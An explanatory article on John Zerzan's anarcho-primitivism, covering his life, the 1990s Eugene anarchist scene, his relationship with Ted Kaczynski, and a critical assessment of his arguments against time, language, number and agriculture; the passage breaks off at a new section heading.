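# John Zerzan and the doctrine of anarcho-primitivism

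## Who is John Zerzan, and how did Eugene become a centre of anarcho-primitivism?

John Zerzan, born in Salem, Oregon, in 1943, is an American anarchist writer and radio host, and probably the best-known advocate of anarcho-primitivism. Anarchists of every kind want to do without the state. Anarcho-primitivists think the state was a late development and that civilization as such is the source of domination. They see the life of hunter-gatherers (people who live mainly from wild plants and animals) as an example of a free society. Zerzan uses "civilization" broadly, to mean the whole order built on farming, the division of labour, cities, states and technology.

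According to Zerzan's doctrine, humans lived for most of their existence in small bands without rulers, and lived rather well. He draws on the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins, whose thesis of the "original affluent society" is that hunter-gatherers met their wants with little work because they wanted little. Zerzan thinks the trouble began with symbolic culture, meaning language, art, number, measured time and ritual, in which signs stand for things. Signs bring mediation, his term for anything that comes between a person and direct experience, such as a word, a clock or a screen. They also encourage reification, the habit of treating a concept or a human arrangement as if it were a thing with its own existence. Then the division of labour, the splitting of tasks among specialists, gave some people power over others. Domestication brought plants and animals under human control and, in Zerzan's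 wider use of the word, tamed people as well. It led to cities, states and machines. Zerzan rejects the neutrality of technology, the view that tools are good or bad only according to their use, so he does not think putting the machines in better hands would help, and he sees leaving civilization altogether as the only remedy.

### From the union to the library

Zerzan came to anarcho-primitivism in stages. In Eugene Weekly's *Don't We Live in a Utopia*, an interview from July 2026, he said he had wanted to do something about domination, and that "the question became enlarging the target". He first read Marx at Stanford, where he took a degree in political science in 1966. He spent part of the hippie years in San Francisco's Haight-Ashbury as what he now calls a "psychedelic Marxist". A job in the city's welfare department led him to the Social Service Employees' Union, where he was an organiser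 from 1967 to 1970 and served as vice-president and then president.

A local group of situationists, radicals who believed unions and left-wing parties propped up the system, denounced him as a bureaucrat. His writing over the next few years reads almost like a concession to them. From 1974 he published essays in the theory journal *Telos* arguing that unions disciplined workers whose real objection was to work itself. Black & Red, the Detroit press of the writer and printer Fredy Perlman, reprinted one of these essays in a pamphlet the same year.

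Writers in Detroit were blaming civilization several years before Zerzan did. *Fifth Estate*, an underground paper founded there in 1965, was taken over in 1975 by a new staff who had been reading anarchists and situationists. *Introduction to the Origins of Primitivism Set* (Watson, 2010) prefaces a collection of what they went on to print. The earliest primitivist piece is Peter Werbe's unsigned 1977 review of essays by the poet Gary Snyder, subheaded "Civilization is The Culprit". Following Snyder, Werbe argued that the species began to decline when farming replaced hunting and gathering, because stored surpluses allowed the centralized state, the patriarchal family and social classes to develop. He was already citing Sahlins for a hunter-gatherer working week of about 15 hours. But he added that nobody should read this as a call to return to the caves, and a year later he conceded that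 all of us want electric lights and indoor plumbing.

Perlman reached similar conclusions at about the same time as Zerzan. His best-known book, *Against His-Story, Against Leviathan!* (1983), describes the state as a dead machine made of living people. It recounts history from ancient Sumer onwards as the growth of this machine and those people's attempts to escape it.

In 1978 John and Paula Zerzan wrote to *Fifth Estate* from San Francisco to complain that the paper sold books at a profit and left its articles unsigned. They blamed cynicism that the staff had picked up from Jacques Camatte, a French theorist who held that capital had domesticated human beings completely. The staff replied that they found the letter's tone moralistic, and that John's job at a library was not much less obnoxious than theirs. Domestication, which was Camatte's idea in this dispute, later became one of Zerzan's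 own central terms.

Zerzan's thinking changed in the autumn of 1981, when he had just moved back to Oregon. He was in the University of Oregon library, following up a question from the philosopher Herbert Marcuse about whether anyone can redeem the past. That led him to the historian of religion Mircea Eliade, who described a mythical time of creation in which time did not yet exist. Eliade was writing about what religious people long for, but Zerzan wondered whether it might be literally true: "maybe that's the way we were, in fact, in practice", as he told Eugene Weekly. He went to the anthropology only afterwards, to check the idea, and he calls that reading "a total turning point".

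Zerzan found the lost paradise in a book about myth and looked for evidence afterwards. That doesn't make the evidence bad, but it suggests he knew what he hoped to find, which is reason for a little wariness. The memoir quotes a fellow anarchist, Bob Black, describing him as a religious thinker in search of the original sin, and Zerzan partly concedes the point, allowing that there is "some truth to that".

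Zerzan added an attack on symbolic culture to the Detroit argument, in essays on time, language and number that he wrote during the 1980s. *Fifth Estate* published both the essays and criticism of them. David Watson, writing as George Bradford, answered the essay on time in 1983 and called the idea of an original "no-time" a myth. Watson never gave up on what he calls "some kind of reasoned primitivism", but by 2010 he thought that much of self-proclaimed anarcho-primitivism had become "simplistic, dogmatic, and sometimes fascistic". Zerzan seems to have joined an existing current and then taken it further than most of its founders wanted.

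### The books

Nearly all of Zerzan's books are collections of essays. The main ones are these:

- *Elements of Refusal* (1988) contains the "origins" essays on time, language, number, art and farming, along with earlier work on labour history.
- *Future Primitive and Other Essays* (1994) sets out the anthropological case for hunter-gatherer life in its title essay. It found most of its readers after the Kaczynski trial and the Seattle protests.
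- *Against Civilization* (1999, expanded in 2005) is an anthology of other writers that Zerzan edited.
- *Running on Emptiness* (2002) continues the argument about symbols and reprints Zerzan's first essay on the Unabomber.
- *Twilight of the Machines* (2008) turns to mass society and high technology, in a more hopeful mood than the title suggests.
- *A People's History of Civilization* (2018) goes through the record from the first farmers to the present, with chapters on workers' revolts.
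- *When We Are Human* (2021) came out of the pandemic. The closure of the university library forced Zerzan, who had sometimes browsed there seven days a week, to do his research in an online database, according to Eugene Weekly's *From A to Zerzan* (2021).

Feral House, Zerzan's usual publisher, announced his memoir, *The Education of an Anarchist*, for 24 September 2024, at 238 pages, and some bibliographies list it as a 2024 book. However, the German bookseller jpc listed it as not yet published, and in July 2026 Eugene Weekly reported that another publisher, El Sur Es America, had recently published the memoir as *Often in the Right Place: The Education of an Anarchist*. Most likely, the Feral House edition never appeared and the book came out two years late with a longer title.

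### Whiteaker and after

To explain why teenagers in a college town began breaking windows, one has to look at Whiteaker, Eugene's oldest and poorest neighbourhood. Zerzan and Gicker (1999) told the neighbourhood's story to readers of *Fifth Estate* in *Anarchy in Eugene*, an openly partisan account by participants.

Zerzan and Gicker start with Icky's Tea House, which from 1994 to 1997 offered a library, video nights, bicycle repair and food for homeless people, nearly all of it free. A punk benefit in May 1996 for Ted Kaczynski, whom the FBI had arrested as the Unabomber a month earlier, hurt Icky's relations with its neighbours. According to a press clipping in the City of Eugene's files, Icky's nearly lost its premises. The lease was running out, a resident and a nearby grocer were circulating fliers that urged people to ring the property managers, and the city objected to neglected permits.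 Zerzan and Gicker call the closure a bitter defeat. They do not claim that Zerzan ran Icky's, and other Whiteaker residents later opened a successor, the Shamrock House infoshop. One of them, named only as Lewis in Eugene Weekly's *The Bums Will Always Lose* (2015), recalled the hope of those two years: "It's a big machine. It's got to crack somewhere; why not here".

Protests over trees did as much as Icky's to build the movement. In June 1997 police used pepper spray to bring down people sitting in downtown trees that the city wanted to fell for a parking garage. The spray also hit bystanders, and a small group smashed the windows of the software company Symantec. The next year activists began a long tree-sit at Fall Creek, outside the city, to stop the logging of old forest. Dean Rimerman, one of those involved, told Seattle Weekly for its article *The new anarchists* that Fall Creek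 was where working-class kids from Eugene's streets first encountered both the woods and anarchist decision-making. This seems the best explanation of why the movement grew in Eugene. Few other cities with anarchists and a university also had a logging conflict near a poor neighbourhood that feared gentrification, and a resident author whose theory connected the two.

From the summer of 1998, anarchists in Whiteaker and beyond repeatedly vandalised banks, fast-food chains and businesses they accused of driving out the poor. The Blair Island Cafe closed after repeated damage. In October, about a dozen masked people wrecked displays in a Nike shop and threw the stock over a balcony into a fountain. Police then searched a family's house for seven hours because a 15-year-old's fingerprints were on a flyer left at the protest. According to Seattle Weekly, the teenager was Brenton Gicker, Zerzan's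 co-author. The Fifth Estate article describes the raid in the third person, as an outrage against a local teenager.

The largest clash came on 18 June 1999, when a street party timed to coincide with a summit of rich countries turned into a roaming march of about 200 people. Seattle Weekly reported about $20,000 in damage and 20 arrests. The Daily Emerald, the university's student paper, reported more than 25 arrests, two people in hospital and over a hundred with minor injuries from tear gas. One marcher, Rob Thaxton, known as Rob los Ricos, spent seven years in prison for hitting a police officer with a rock. The mayor, Jim Torrey, began calling Eugene the anarchist capital of the United States.

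Zerzan's own part was to write, talk to reporters and defend the people who broke things. Seattle Weekly described several dozen activists, most in their teens or early twenties, who had gathered around Zerzan, a mild-mannered 55-year-old whom *60 Minutes*, CNN and the BBC were all trying to reach. Asked whether breaking windows could hold off gentrification, he answered, "Show me something else that works." He said that no anarchists had planned the June riot. None of these accounts describes him throwing rocks himself.

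Many people on Eugene's left still blamed Zerzan. Cindy Noblitt, a well-known local activist, called him "a very divisive and negative fellow" and doubted that anyone could build a noncoercive society by coercion. She also thought the business cycle had more to do with gentrification than any café did. That objection is harder for Zerzan to answer, since his evidence of success was one closed restaurant.

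Eugene's reputation spread nationally that November, when protesters tried to shut down the World Trade Organization's meeting in Seattle. Most blocked streets, but masked groups broke the windows of chain stores downtown. Journalists traced the window-breaking to Eugene. Groups had certainly travelled from there, but anarchists came from many places and most were not primitivists.

The movement's main journal, *Green Anarchy*, came out of the years after Seattle and ran to 25 issues before ending in 2008. Zerzan was one of its editors, and the anthology drawn from it closes with his essay on silence. By 2008 the scene around the journal had largely gone. In December 2005 federal agents began arresting people for a string of arsons by the Earth Liberation Front and the Animal Liberation Front, underground networks that attacked property in defence of nature and animals. One fire did $12 million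 of damage at a Colorado ski resort in 1998. Ten defendants pleaded guilty, and in 2007 a judge in Eugene gave them sentences of up to 13 years. Prosecutors did not charge Zerzan. He told the Daily Emerald that by 2006 "the whole thing was done" and everybody "had headed for the hills", which closely fits the timing of the arrests.

His radio programme survived. It began on a pirate station in Whiteaker, where listeners couldn't phone in and Zerzan mostly read aloud from favourite texts. After police raided the station, he moved around 2000 to KWVA, the university's station, which has broadcast *AnarchyRadio* since. In 2024, at 80, he cut it from weekly to twice a month.

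### Kaczynski

Ted Kaczynski was a mathematician who left academic life for a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he killed three people and injured 23 with bombs, many of them sent by post. At the end of April 1995 the *New York Times* printed parts of a letter in which the still-unidentified bomber offered to stop if a newspaper published his manifesto against industrial society. The *Times* then sent a reporter, Kenneth Noble, to Eugene. According to Sherman's *Anarchy in the USA*, Zerzan had two books out by then and made his living as a babysitter. Zerzan told Noble it was "kind of unfortunate that it depends on spectacular violence" to get such ideas into print. That same month he told the *San Francisco Chronicle* (1995) that he endorsed the bomber's ideas but took no responsibility for his actions.

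A few months later, Zerzan (1995) gave his considered view in *Whose Unabomber?*, raising two objections. First, he argued that the bomber had picked the wrong enemy, because humanity had gone wrong by taking up farming, and removing industry would leave war, religion, the state and the subjugation of women in place. Second, he objected that mailing bombs was "too random", because children or mail carriers might die and "collateral harm is not justifiable".

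This second objection covers only bystanders. Zerzan wrote that the intended victims were "little Eichmanns" whom only the bomber had ever called to account, and he asked, without answering, whether it was really unethical to try to stop them. The essay opens with a letter he sent in 1983 to the artificial intelligence researcher Marvin Minsky, calling Minsky vermin. Sherman describes Zerzan as a lifelong pacifist, which is hard to reconcile with an essay in which he sneers at "anarcho-pacifists" for their tired civil disobedience.

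Sean Fleming, a political theorist who went through Kaczynski's papers, concluded in 2021 that Kaczynski had not read Zerzan before submitting the manifesto. People had assumed that Zerzan influenced it because the two men sound alike on many pages. UnHerd's *Is anti-tech terrorism the wave of the future?* (2021) traces the manifesto's ideas to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. In *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, Fleming (2024) reports that Kaczynski had not even heard of Zerzan until after his arrest. Fleming cites something Kaczynski wrote in 2001, so this claim rests partly on the word of a man who by then wanted distance from anarchists. But the wider archive, which includes the journals and notes from the cabin, supports the same conclusion. It also counts against Sherman's suggestion that both men had drawn on Heidegger,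 since Kaczynski knew of Heidegger and detested him.

Zerzan and Kaczynski became close for a while. Zerzan visited him before the 1998 conviction and told the Daily Emerald that he came away thinking "we have the same ideas". Fleming counts Zerzan among Kaczynski's closest confidants. Their letters show how the friendship ended. In 2001 Kaczynski told Zerzan that anyone who ranked women's issues, gay rights or animal rights above "getting rid of the technosystem" should leave technology to serious people. Zerzan replied in 2003 that the forms of oppression are connected and that single-issue politics should always be criticised.

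The disagreement repeated the first objection of 1995, and neither man could concede without giving up his main thesis. Kaczynski wanted to destroy a system of machines and techniques, and equality was not part of his aim, while Zerzan wanted to end every form of domination, including technology. Kaczynski later wrote an essay attacking the anarcho-primitivist picture of primitive life, and in 2014 Zerzan said the two were no longer on friendly terms. Fleming concludes that Kaczynski, who died in 2023, was a primitivist but never an anarcho-primitivist.

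In 2026 Zerzan recalled that when the Unabomber became major news, nearly everyone else in anti-technology circles hid in terror, while he saw the attention as "a marvelous opportunity". He told Eugene Weekly, "I don't advocate for sending bombs in the mail; never have." That much matches what he wrote in 1995. He then added, "Maybe it's somebody's way to go, but it's certainly not mine." He still declines to say that the bomber was wrong to target the people he did.

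## Why does Zerzan treat language, time and number as forms of domination?

In his three *Fifth Estate* essays of 1983 to 1985, Zerzan looked for domination in habits of mind, whereas anarchists usually look for it in institutions such as the police, the landlord or the Church. He argued that time, language and number separated people from the world long before there were kings, and that kings could rule because people had already accepted this separation.

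Zerzan's reasoning is much the same for all three. People begin to treat unlike things as alike, such as two moments, two deer or two leaves. They reify the category, forgetting that they made it. Then somebody takes control of the calendar, the words or the accounts, and uses them to control other people.

### Time

In *Beginning of Time, End of Time* (1983), Zerzan calls time "the first lie of social life". He accepts that early people were aware of intervals and noticed dusk following noon, but he thinks they had no idea of time as an unbroken, abstract thread that links all events and exists independently of them. In his view, hunter-gatherers lived in a continuous present, which he calls "no-time". His evidence is second-hand, from ethnographic reports that Pawnee life had "a rhythm but not a progression", that the Nuer of East Africa had no separate concept of time, and that the Hopi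 language made no reference to past, present or future.

In Zerzan's history, a sense of time brings a sense of loss, and people compensate by taking control of space, a process he calls spatialization. He counts population growth, war chariots, fixed property and the voyages of discovery as examples. Farming produced a surplus that fed priests, who watched the sky and announced what was coming, and Maya priests gained great influence through their calendar. Around 400, Augustine replaced the cyclical view of time with a linear one that began at Creation. Benedictine monasteries ran the day by timetable, and fourteenth-century mechanical clocks divided it into equal units regardless of daylight or the task in hand. The historian E. P. Thompson had described industrial capitalism imposing clock discipline on workers, but Zerzan reverses the order and says the clock prepared the way for the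 factory.

He also reads past revolts as revolts against time, citing a report that fighters in the July Revolution of 1830 shot at the tower clocks. Some of his speculation is wild, such as his suggestion that it is "not inconceivable" that the Black Death was "a massive, visceral reaction to the attack of modern time".

The history of priests and clocks is plausible enough, since whoever sets the calendar can tell others when to plant, pay and worship. But it shows at most that managing time can be a way of controlling people. Zerzan needs the much stronger claim that any awareness of time is already alienation, which his own comrades criticized directly.

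Bob Brubaker, another *Fifth Estate* writer, replied in the same issue with *What Time Is It?* (1983), asking what had caused the sense of time. Zerzan suggests that the division of labour grew out of rising population. But he also calls rising population a form of spatialization, which he treats as a response to time, so the sense of time must have come first, and its origin is left unexplained. Elsewhere Zerzan traces the trouble to early infancy. In that case, Brubaker pointed out, every person in every culture goes through it, and there was never an unalienated people to learn from. Brubaker thought "no-time" was a different sense of time, which people felt as rhythm before anyone measured it. The Pawnee example fits Brubaker's reading better than Zerzan's.

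Watson continued the attack in the next issue, in a piece reprinted in *The Origins of Primitivism*. Zerzan, he wrote, "fails to produce a single, known human society" without time. Neanderthals buried their dead, which suggests that they knew they would die, and even foraging has its seasons and best hours. Watson distinguished being conscious of time from regulating it. He argued that the first farmers submitted to armed elites who claimed to represent the calendar, and that knowing when to plant had not enslaved them. He also asked what would stop people who had abolished history from repeating it.

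In a short answer, Zerzan called his essay a "conjecture/dream/hypothesis", admitted that nobody, himself included, had adequately defined time, and declined to defend the particulars. He complained that conservative fear made his critics want to reform time rather than get rid of it. His retreat would have been reasonable if he had stuck to it, but in *Time and Time Again*, Zerzan (2018) states flatly, "Once we lived without time." The reissued essay leaves out the sentence about the Black Death but keeps the one about the Hopi, even though the linguist Ekkehart Malotki had filled more than six hundred pages with Hopi expressions for time in *Hopi Time*, published in 1983, the same year as Zerzan's essay.

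The Hopi sentence is part of a wider problem with his use of quotations. The manuscript had 109 footnotes, but the paper had no room to print them, so readers could not check the many famous writers he cited. Brubaker checked some of them. Zerzan quotes Henri Frankfort, Mircea Eliade and Lucien Lévy-Bruhl in support of timelessness, but Brubaker found that each was describing what he took to be a primitive sense of time. When Brubaker raised doubts by letter, Zerzan sent him a passage from the political theorist John Gunnell. Gunnell had cut off a sentence by the philosopher Ernst Cassirer at a semicolon, just before Cassirer described the rhythms that people in mythic cultures do feel. Gunnell also thought that time emerged after the first states, whereas Zerzan thinks it came before them.

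### Language

In *Language* (1984), Zerzan calls language "the fundamental ideology". He uses "ideology" in a sense he takes from Marxist writers, to mean a false picture of the world that keeps people in their place and that they mistake for fact. Children don't choose the words or grammar of their mother tongue, and soon they can't see past them. Zerzan calls grammar "the invisible 'thought control' of our invisible prison". The link between a sound and a thing is arbitrary, yet it comes to feel natural. Because English has the noun "mind", its speakers imagine an object that lives independently inside the body.

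Zerzan argues that naming is a form of mastery. He points to Adam naming the animals in Genesis and quotes Oswald Spengler: "To name anything by a name is to win power over it." Someone who calls an animal "a deer" groups it with every other deer and ignores whatever is peculiar to it, which makes the animal easier to plan for, trade or give orders about. This seems right but incomplete, since people also use names to warn each other and to call for help. Writing about number a year later, Zerzan praises hunter-gatherers for their intimate knowledge of local plants and says that prehistoric languages were rich in words for things touched and felt. If so, people who, by his account, dominated nothing still did a great deal of naming.

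Zerzan blames the early division of labour for the origin of speech. The psychologist Julian Jaynes had concluded that speech came late, because technology would have changed more if humans had been talking for two million years. Zerzan suggests that people were resisting both speech and new technology. If Sahlins was right that early humans had plenty of leisure, they had time to develop language, and Zerzan infers that they rejected it for thousands of generations.

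Even if early humans had no language, it doesn't follow that they rejected it. To reject speech, a community would need some idea of what speech was, and would have to pass the decision on, without words, to children who had never encountered it. Zerzan offers no evidence that this happened. His claims about early grammar are also hard to test. He writes that verbs once made up about half of all words and that language still had no tenses at the end of the Old Stone Age. But writing is little more than 5,000 years old, and most linguists doubt that anyone can reconstruct a language spoken much more than 10,000 years ago.

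Zerzan uses language to attack language, as he acknowledges. He describes himself as "enclosed in language" and concedes that "language reifies the resistance to reification". He can do this without absurdity, just as a prisoner can describe a prison from the inside. A harder difficulty is that if words always falsify, his criticism of them does too. If they are sometimes accurate, as any essayist has to assume, the fault lies in particular ways of using them, and abolishing language looks like the wrong cure. Zerzan never settles which he means. He ends by hoping for "a world of the face-to-face, in which even names can be forgotten".

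The essay drew many letters. In Fifth Estate's *Letters* (1984), Zerzan protested that his critics had ignored his two main claims, that language is the model for ideology and that it came from the division of labour. David DeVries, a San Francisco reader, thought the paper had mocked a man for sharing a vision. "Bob B." replied for the paper that anyone who uses scholarly evidence to support a vision has to expect counter-evidence. His point seems fair, and it applies to all three essays.

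### Number

Zerzan's argument in *Number* (1985) starts from the point that no two leaves are the same, so anyone who says "nine leaves" ignores every difference between them. He cites the anthropologist Franz Boas, who thought people have no need to count until they lose sight of the individuality of things. Zerzan calls number "impoverished naming". A name at least identifies the kind of thing, while the number nine is the same whether the things counted are leaves, debts or prisoners.

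Zerzan's best example is a large family that sits down to dinner and notices, without counting, that somebody is missing. Suppose there are nine in the family and eight have sat down. A visitor who knows only that there should be nine can count heads and conclude that one person is absent, but not who. The mother glances round the table and sees that Rosa isn't there. If a neighbour's child then slips into Rosa's chair, the visitor counts nine and is satisfied, but the mother still sees that Rosa is missing. She knows more than the visitor because the nine are not interchangeable to her.

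The dinner table example shows that people can keep track of a group without numbers, and that a head count leaves out what a family cares about. But it doesn't show that counting is harmful. A teacher on a school trip counts the children and then asks who is missing, and the count helps her look after them. Recognition also works only for things people know individually, such as nine relatives or perhaps a band of thirty. It would hardly work for two hundred arrows or the days left until a meeting. The example also suggests that early people might have lacked numbers because they seldom needed them. Zerzan says this too, but he adds that there was "an immense resistance" to abstraction, and nothing in the example supports that.

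Psychologists have run something close to a test. The Pirahã, a few hundred people who live mostly by fishing, hunting and gathering on a river in the Brazilian Amazon, have no exact number words. In *Numerical Cognition Without Words* (2004), Peter Gordon asked Pirahã adults to match sets of small objects such as batteries. They did well with two or three but became less accurate as the sets grew. Michael Frank, Daniel Everett and colleagues, in *Number as a Cognitive Technology* (2008), first tested the vocabulary. As they took spools of thread away from a pile of ten, some speakers started using the supposed word for "one" when six were left. They then asked people to match rows of spools with balloons. People were nearly always right when they could see the spools, even with larger sets, but could only approximate when the experimenters hid the row or dropped objects one by one into a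 can. Caleb Everett and Keren Madora (2012) tested another village and found mistakes above three even with everything in view. They suspected that earlier number lessons had helped the people in Frank's study. The matching result is in dispute, but all three teams found that people without number words have trouble remembering exact quantities.

This gives Zerzan some support, since it shows that a people can manage without exact counting. But the Pirahã had not refused it. Daniel Everett reported in 2005 that they had asked for evening classes in arithmetic because they suspected river traders of cheating them. After eight months nobody had learned to count to ten. Numbers did give the traders an advantage, much as Zerzan would predict, but the Pirahã suffered because they lacked them.

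Zerzan's historical argument begins with the claim that sharing and counting are "relative opposites". People who give freely keep no tally, he argues, but people who exchange have to decide how many fish a pot is worth, which leads to standard measures. He accepts the view that people first used number systems to control their flocks, although he also remarks that herders could notice a particular animal was missing because they knew its face. Farming brought surpluses, along with the jars, bins and granaries to hold them. In Sumer, between about 3500 and 3000 BC, officials and merchants were writing inventories, deeds of sale, contracts and interest payments. This account of record-keeping is the soundest part of the essay, because most of the earliest tablets from Mesopotamia are administrative records. The contrast with sharing is weaker, because a hunter who divides a carcass fairly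 among the households of a camp has to pay some attention to how many households there are.

People began herding only around 10,000 or 11,000 years ago, which may also be far too late to explain the origin of counting. Archaeologists found a baboon bone with 29 notches at Border Cave in South Africa that is more than 40,000 years old. Francesco d'Errico and colleagues examined it under a microscope and concluded that someone had cut the notches with several different tools, as someone might when adding to a record over time. The notched bone from Ishango, in the Congo, is about 20,000 years old. Nobody knows what the marks stood for, and some notches may be decoration. But if even one of these bones is a tally, hunter-gatherers invented counting before anyone kept herds.

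Zerzan uses the Trobriand Islanders of the western Pacific to illustrate the undivided life of hunter-gatherers, citing the anthropologist Dorothy Lee's claim that they did no job for the sake of a reward beyond the work itself. But the Trobrianders are yam gardeners with hereditary chiefs, and Bronislaw Malinowski described them counting the harvest by the basket. Even if Lee was describing an attitude to work rather than a way of getting food, that attitude existed alongside gardening, chiefs and arithmetic, which is worse for Zerzan's argument than mistaking them for hunter-gatherers.

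He also claims that the root meanings of "number" include "to take, especially to steal" and "taken, seized, hence…numb". These are the meanings of "nim", an old word for stealing, and of "numb", both from the Old English verb *niman*, to take. "Number" reached English through French from the Latin *numerus*. Some dictionaries trace *numerus* and *niman* to one conjectural prehistoric root, so he didn't invent the connection. But the speakers of that ancestral language already kept herds, so their vocabulary isn't evidence of how anyone first counted. Zerzan reused the pun in the title of a later essay, "Numb and Number".

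### One thesis about symbols

"The Case Against Art" (1986) extended this criticism to painting and sculpture. In Zerzan's view, art appeared late in the Old Stone Age, when communal life was starting to break down. Images and rituals, which he thinks an intact society would not have needed, held the group together and marked membership and rank. The shaman who produced them became the first specialist.

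In "Running on Emptiness", the title essay of his 2002 book, Zerzan argues that the more people live among symbols, the less they experience things directly. In his account, the division of labour gradually took hold and made people uneasy, and they developed time, language, art, number and ritual to manage the unease. Farming came last. He sees symbols as both a symptom of the damage and a means of deepening it. "Only what is repressed needs to be symbolized", he writes. He thinks the senses also weakened, especially smell and touch, and mentions Bushmen who can see four of Jupiter's moons with the naked eye. He also repeats a report of telepathy among the !Kung from Laurens van der Post, whose biographer, J. D. F. Jones, later showed that he had invented a good deal.

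The essay is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. In 1984 Zerzan relied on the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf for the idea that language determines all of a person's thinking. Here he cites patients who lost their speech but could still reason, and concludes that thought does not depend on language. Neuroscientists who study such patients today largely agree. But if thought can continue without words, the invisible prison of language does not fully confine it.

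A bigger problem is that every hunter-gatherer people anthropologists have met talks, sings and tells stories. Zerzan holds up these same peoples as examples of freedom and equality. Either language and ritual are compatible with a free society, or his examples are not free. He tries to avoid this problem by reporting that the Pygmies of the Ituri forest, as Colin Turnbull described them, live "with no religion or culture". Turnbull's best-known book on them, *The Forest People*, describes at length the *molimo*, a ceremony in which the men sing to the forest night after night. Zerzan might answer that living hunter-gatherers have already fallen part of the way, as he says of time. In that case the free society existed too long ago for anyone to observe it. He calls his account of how it all began "a tentative thesis supported by all that victimizes us now", but present misery, however real,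 is poor evidence about the Old Stone Age.

### How old are symbols?

In *Running on Emptiness*, Zerzan dates the oldest cave art to about 30,000 years ago and language to perhaps less than 50,000. Researchers have since moved both dates much earlier. Adhi Agus Oktaviana and colleagues reported in 2026 that a hand stencil on the island of Muna, off Sulawesi, is at least 67,800 years old. People at Blombos Cave in South Africa were engraving patterns on ochre more than 70,000 years ago, and people at Bizmoune in Morocco were making shell beads at least 142,000 years ago. A zigzag on a shell from Java, presumably scratched by *Homo erectus*, is between 430,000 and 540,000 years old, though one zigzag may mean nothing.

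Speech leaves no fossils, so estimates of its age are indirect. Shigeru Miyagawa and colleagues (2025) used genetic evidence to date the earliest known split in our species to about 135,000 years ago. They reasoned that the capacity for language probably existed before the split, because the populations descended from it all have languages of the same basic kind. Dan Dediu and Stephen Levinson argued in 2013 for a date nearer half a million years ago, because they thought Neanderthals spoke as well.

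Zerzan developed his answer in short pieces between 2008 and 2021. In *yes, human*, he writes that early humans were intelligent for an immensely long time without symbols. They made stone tools 3.3 million years ago, and more than 800,000 years ago they crossed at least 20 kilometres of sea to reach the island of Flores. About 1.7 million years ago, somebody seems to have nursed a woman through a crippling illness. He says that when scholars equated intelligence with symbols, they were only making an assumption.

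He has a point. Even with the new dates, skilled toolmaking is far older than any accepted ornament or picture, so toolmakers could evidently plan ahead without making either. But he revises only the dates for intelligence, which gets older with each discovery he reports, while symbolic artefacts stay "a few tens of thousands of years old at best". Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, whom he cites for the early intelligence of our species, argued in the same paper that symbolic behaviour in Africa was also much older than the European cave paintings. Robert Bednarik, whom he cites for intelligence in "a non-symbolic world", has spent much of his career arguing that very early humans did use symbols.

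The revised dates weaken Zerzan's link between symbolic culture and farming most of all. He asks whether it can be "mere coincidence" that symbolic culture appeared alongside domestication and its miseries, but according to the genetic estimate, people could talk more than 120,000 years before farming began.

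## Does the evidence on hunter-gatherers support Zerzan's case against farming and the division of labour?

In Zerzan's history, farming came last, after time, language, number and art, and did the most damage. In *Agriculture*, Zerzan (1988) calls it "the triumph of estrangement" and blames it for property, war, disease and the subjection of women. The *Fifth Estate* text of the essay says that farming arrived as symbols "emerged". Another version says that they "won out", which fits his argument better because he thinks people had long resisted them. Six years later, in *Future Primitive*, he wrote that farming had replaced a couple of million years of "leisure, intimacy with nature, sensual wisdom, sexual equality, and health".

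Zerzan argues that if everyone can find food, nobody can make others obey by withholding it. Specialists change this because they have something that other people need. He thinks the first were shamans, who claimed that they alone could reach the spirits and so gained power over everyone else. He suggests that shamans then used this power to overcome people's resistance to planting. Once people farmed, they stored grain, which he calls "the oldest form of capital", and those who owned it could live off those who didn't. Land became worth fighting over. Fields needed weeding, which children could do, so women had more babies and lost the independence they had enjoyed as gatherers.

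### What started the division of labour?

Zerzan thinks people developed symbols to cope with the division of labour, so something other than symbols must have started it. In *Future Primitive* he calls it a reasonable hypothesis that the division of labour began to open "small fissures" in communal life, and that people didn't notice it because it was so slow and new. This may explain why nobody stopped the division of labour, but not why it began.

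The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Zerzan's belief that early humans were as intelligent as we are and "evidently refused" the division of labour, symbols and farming until very recently. People who had knowingly refused something for two million years would probably have noticed it arriving. Murray Bookchin, an anarchist who wanted ecological communities with modern technology and thought primitivism a disgrace to the movement, mocked Zerzan's account in *Social Anarchism or Lifestyle Anarchism* (1995). In that account, he wrote, early humans gave up speech "the way monks take vows of silence", and then everything went wrong "for reasons known only to God and Zerzan". He also pointed out that *Homo habilis*, which Zerzan includes among those who refused, had a brain about half the size of ours.

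Even Zerzan's own dates put symbols before specialisation, when his argument needs the reverse. His evidence of specialised hunting and plant-gathering is about 15,000 years old, but he dates the first "Venus" figurines, which he counts among the early symbols, to 25,000 years ago. Specialisation may have begun earlier and left no trace, but in that case he has no evidence for it.

Watson, again writing as George Bradford, thought the search for a first cause was itself a mistake. In Fifth Estate's *The Question of Agriculture* (1989), he predicted that Zerzan would go on to find an even deeper alienation, perhaps in the difference between the sexes or between an organism and its surroundings. *Anthropology and John Zerzan* (2005), an anonymous and mostly admiring critique, raises the related worry that civilization looks more inevitable the further back its causes go, which can't be what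 Zerzan wants.

Zerzan rejects the three usual explanations for the origin of farming. He says nobody discovered it by accident, because people who lived off plants must always have known that seeds sprout. He argues that population growth didn't cause farming but followed it. He also denies that a change of climate forced people to farm.

Zerzan is surely right about the seeds. He looks wrong about climate, although it probably didn't force anyone to farm. Greenland ice cores show a sharp warming about 11,700 years ago, after which the climate was far steadier than it had been for tens of thousands of years. Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming had been practically impossible before then. The anthropologist Brian Morris (2024), in *Civilization And Its Discontents*, notes that people took up farming independently in many parts of the world, mostly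 between 8000 and 3000 BC. A change in global climate helps explain that, but it is much less clear why alienation should have reached a crisis in Mexico, China and the Middle East within a few thousand years.

Zerzan prefers the idea that farming began as a religious activity. He thinks people first penned animals for sacrifice, because wild sheep had no useful wool and nobody could have foreseen the docile ox. He also says that squashes were first used as ceremonial rattles. The best evidence for something like this came later, from Göbekli Tepe in Turkey, where archaeologists started digging in 1995. They found large carved pillars that people without domesticated crops or herds had put up more than 11,000 years ago. So large ritual gatherings came before farming there, and may have encouraged it.

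But Zerzan then decides that religion is "too narrow" an explanation, and settles on a "non-rational, cultural force of alienation" that spread through symbols and ended in farming. He has already defined farming as alienation in material form, so saying that alienation produced it only restates the fall. He half admits this in *Future Primitive*, where he follows his answer by calling the change "still a bewildering phenomenon".

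### Did hunter-gatherers work less?

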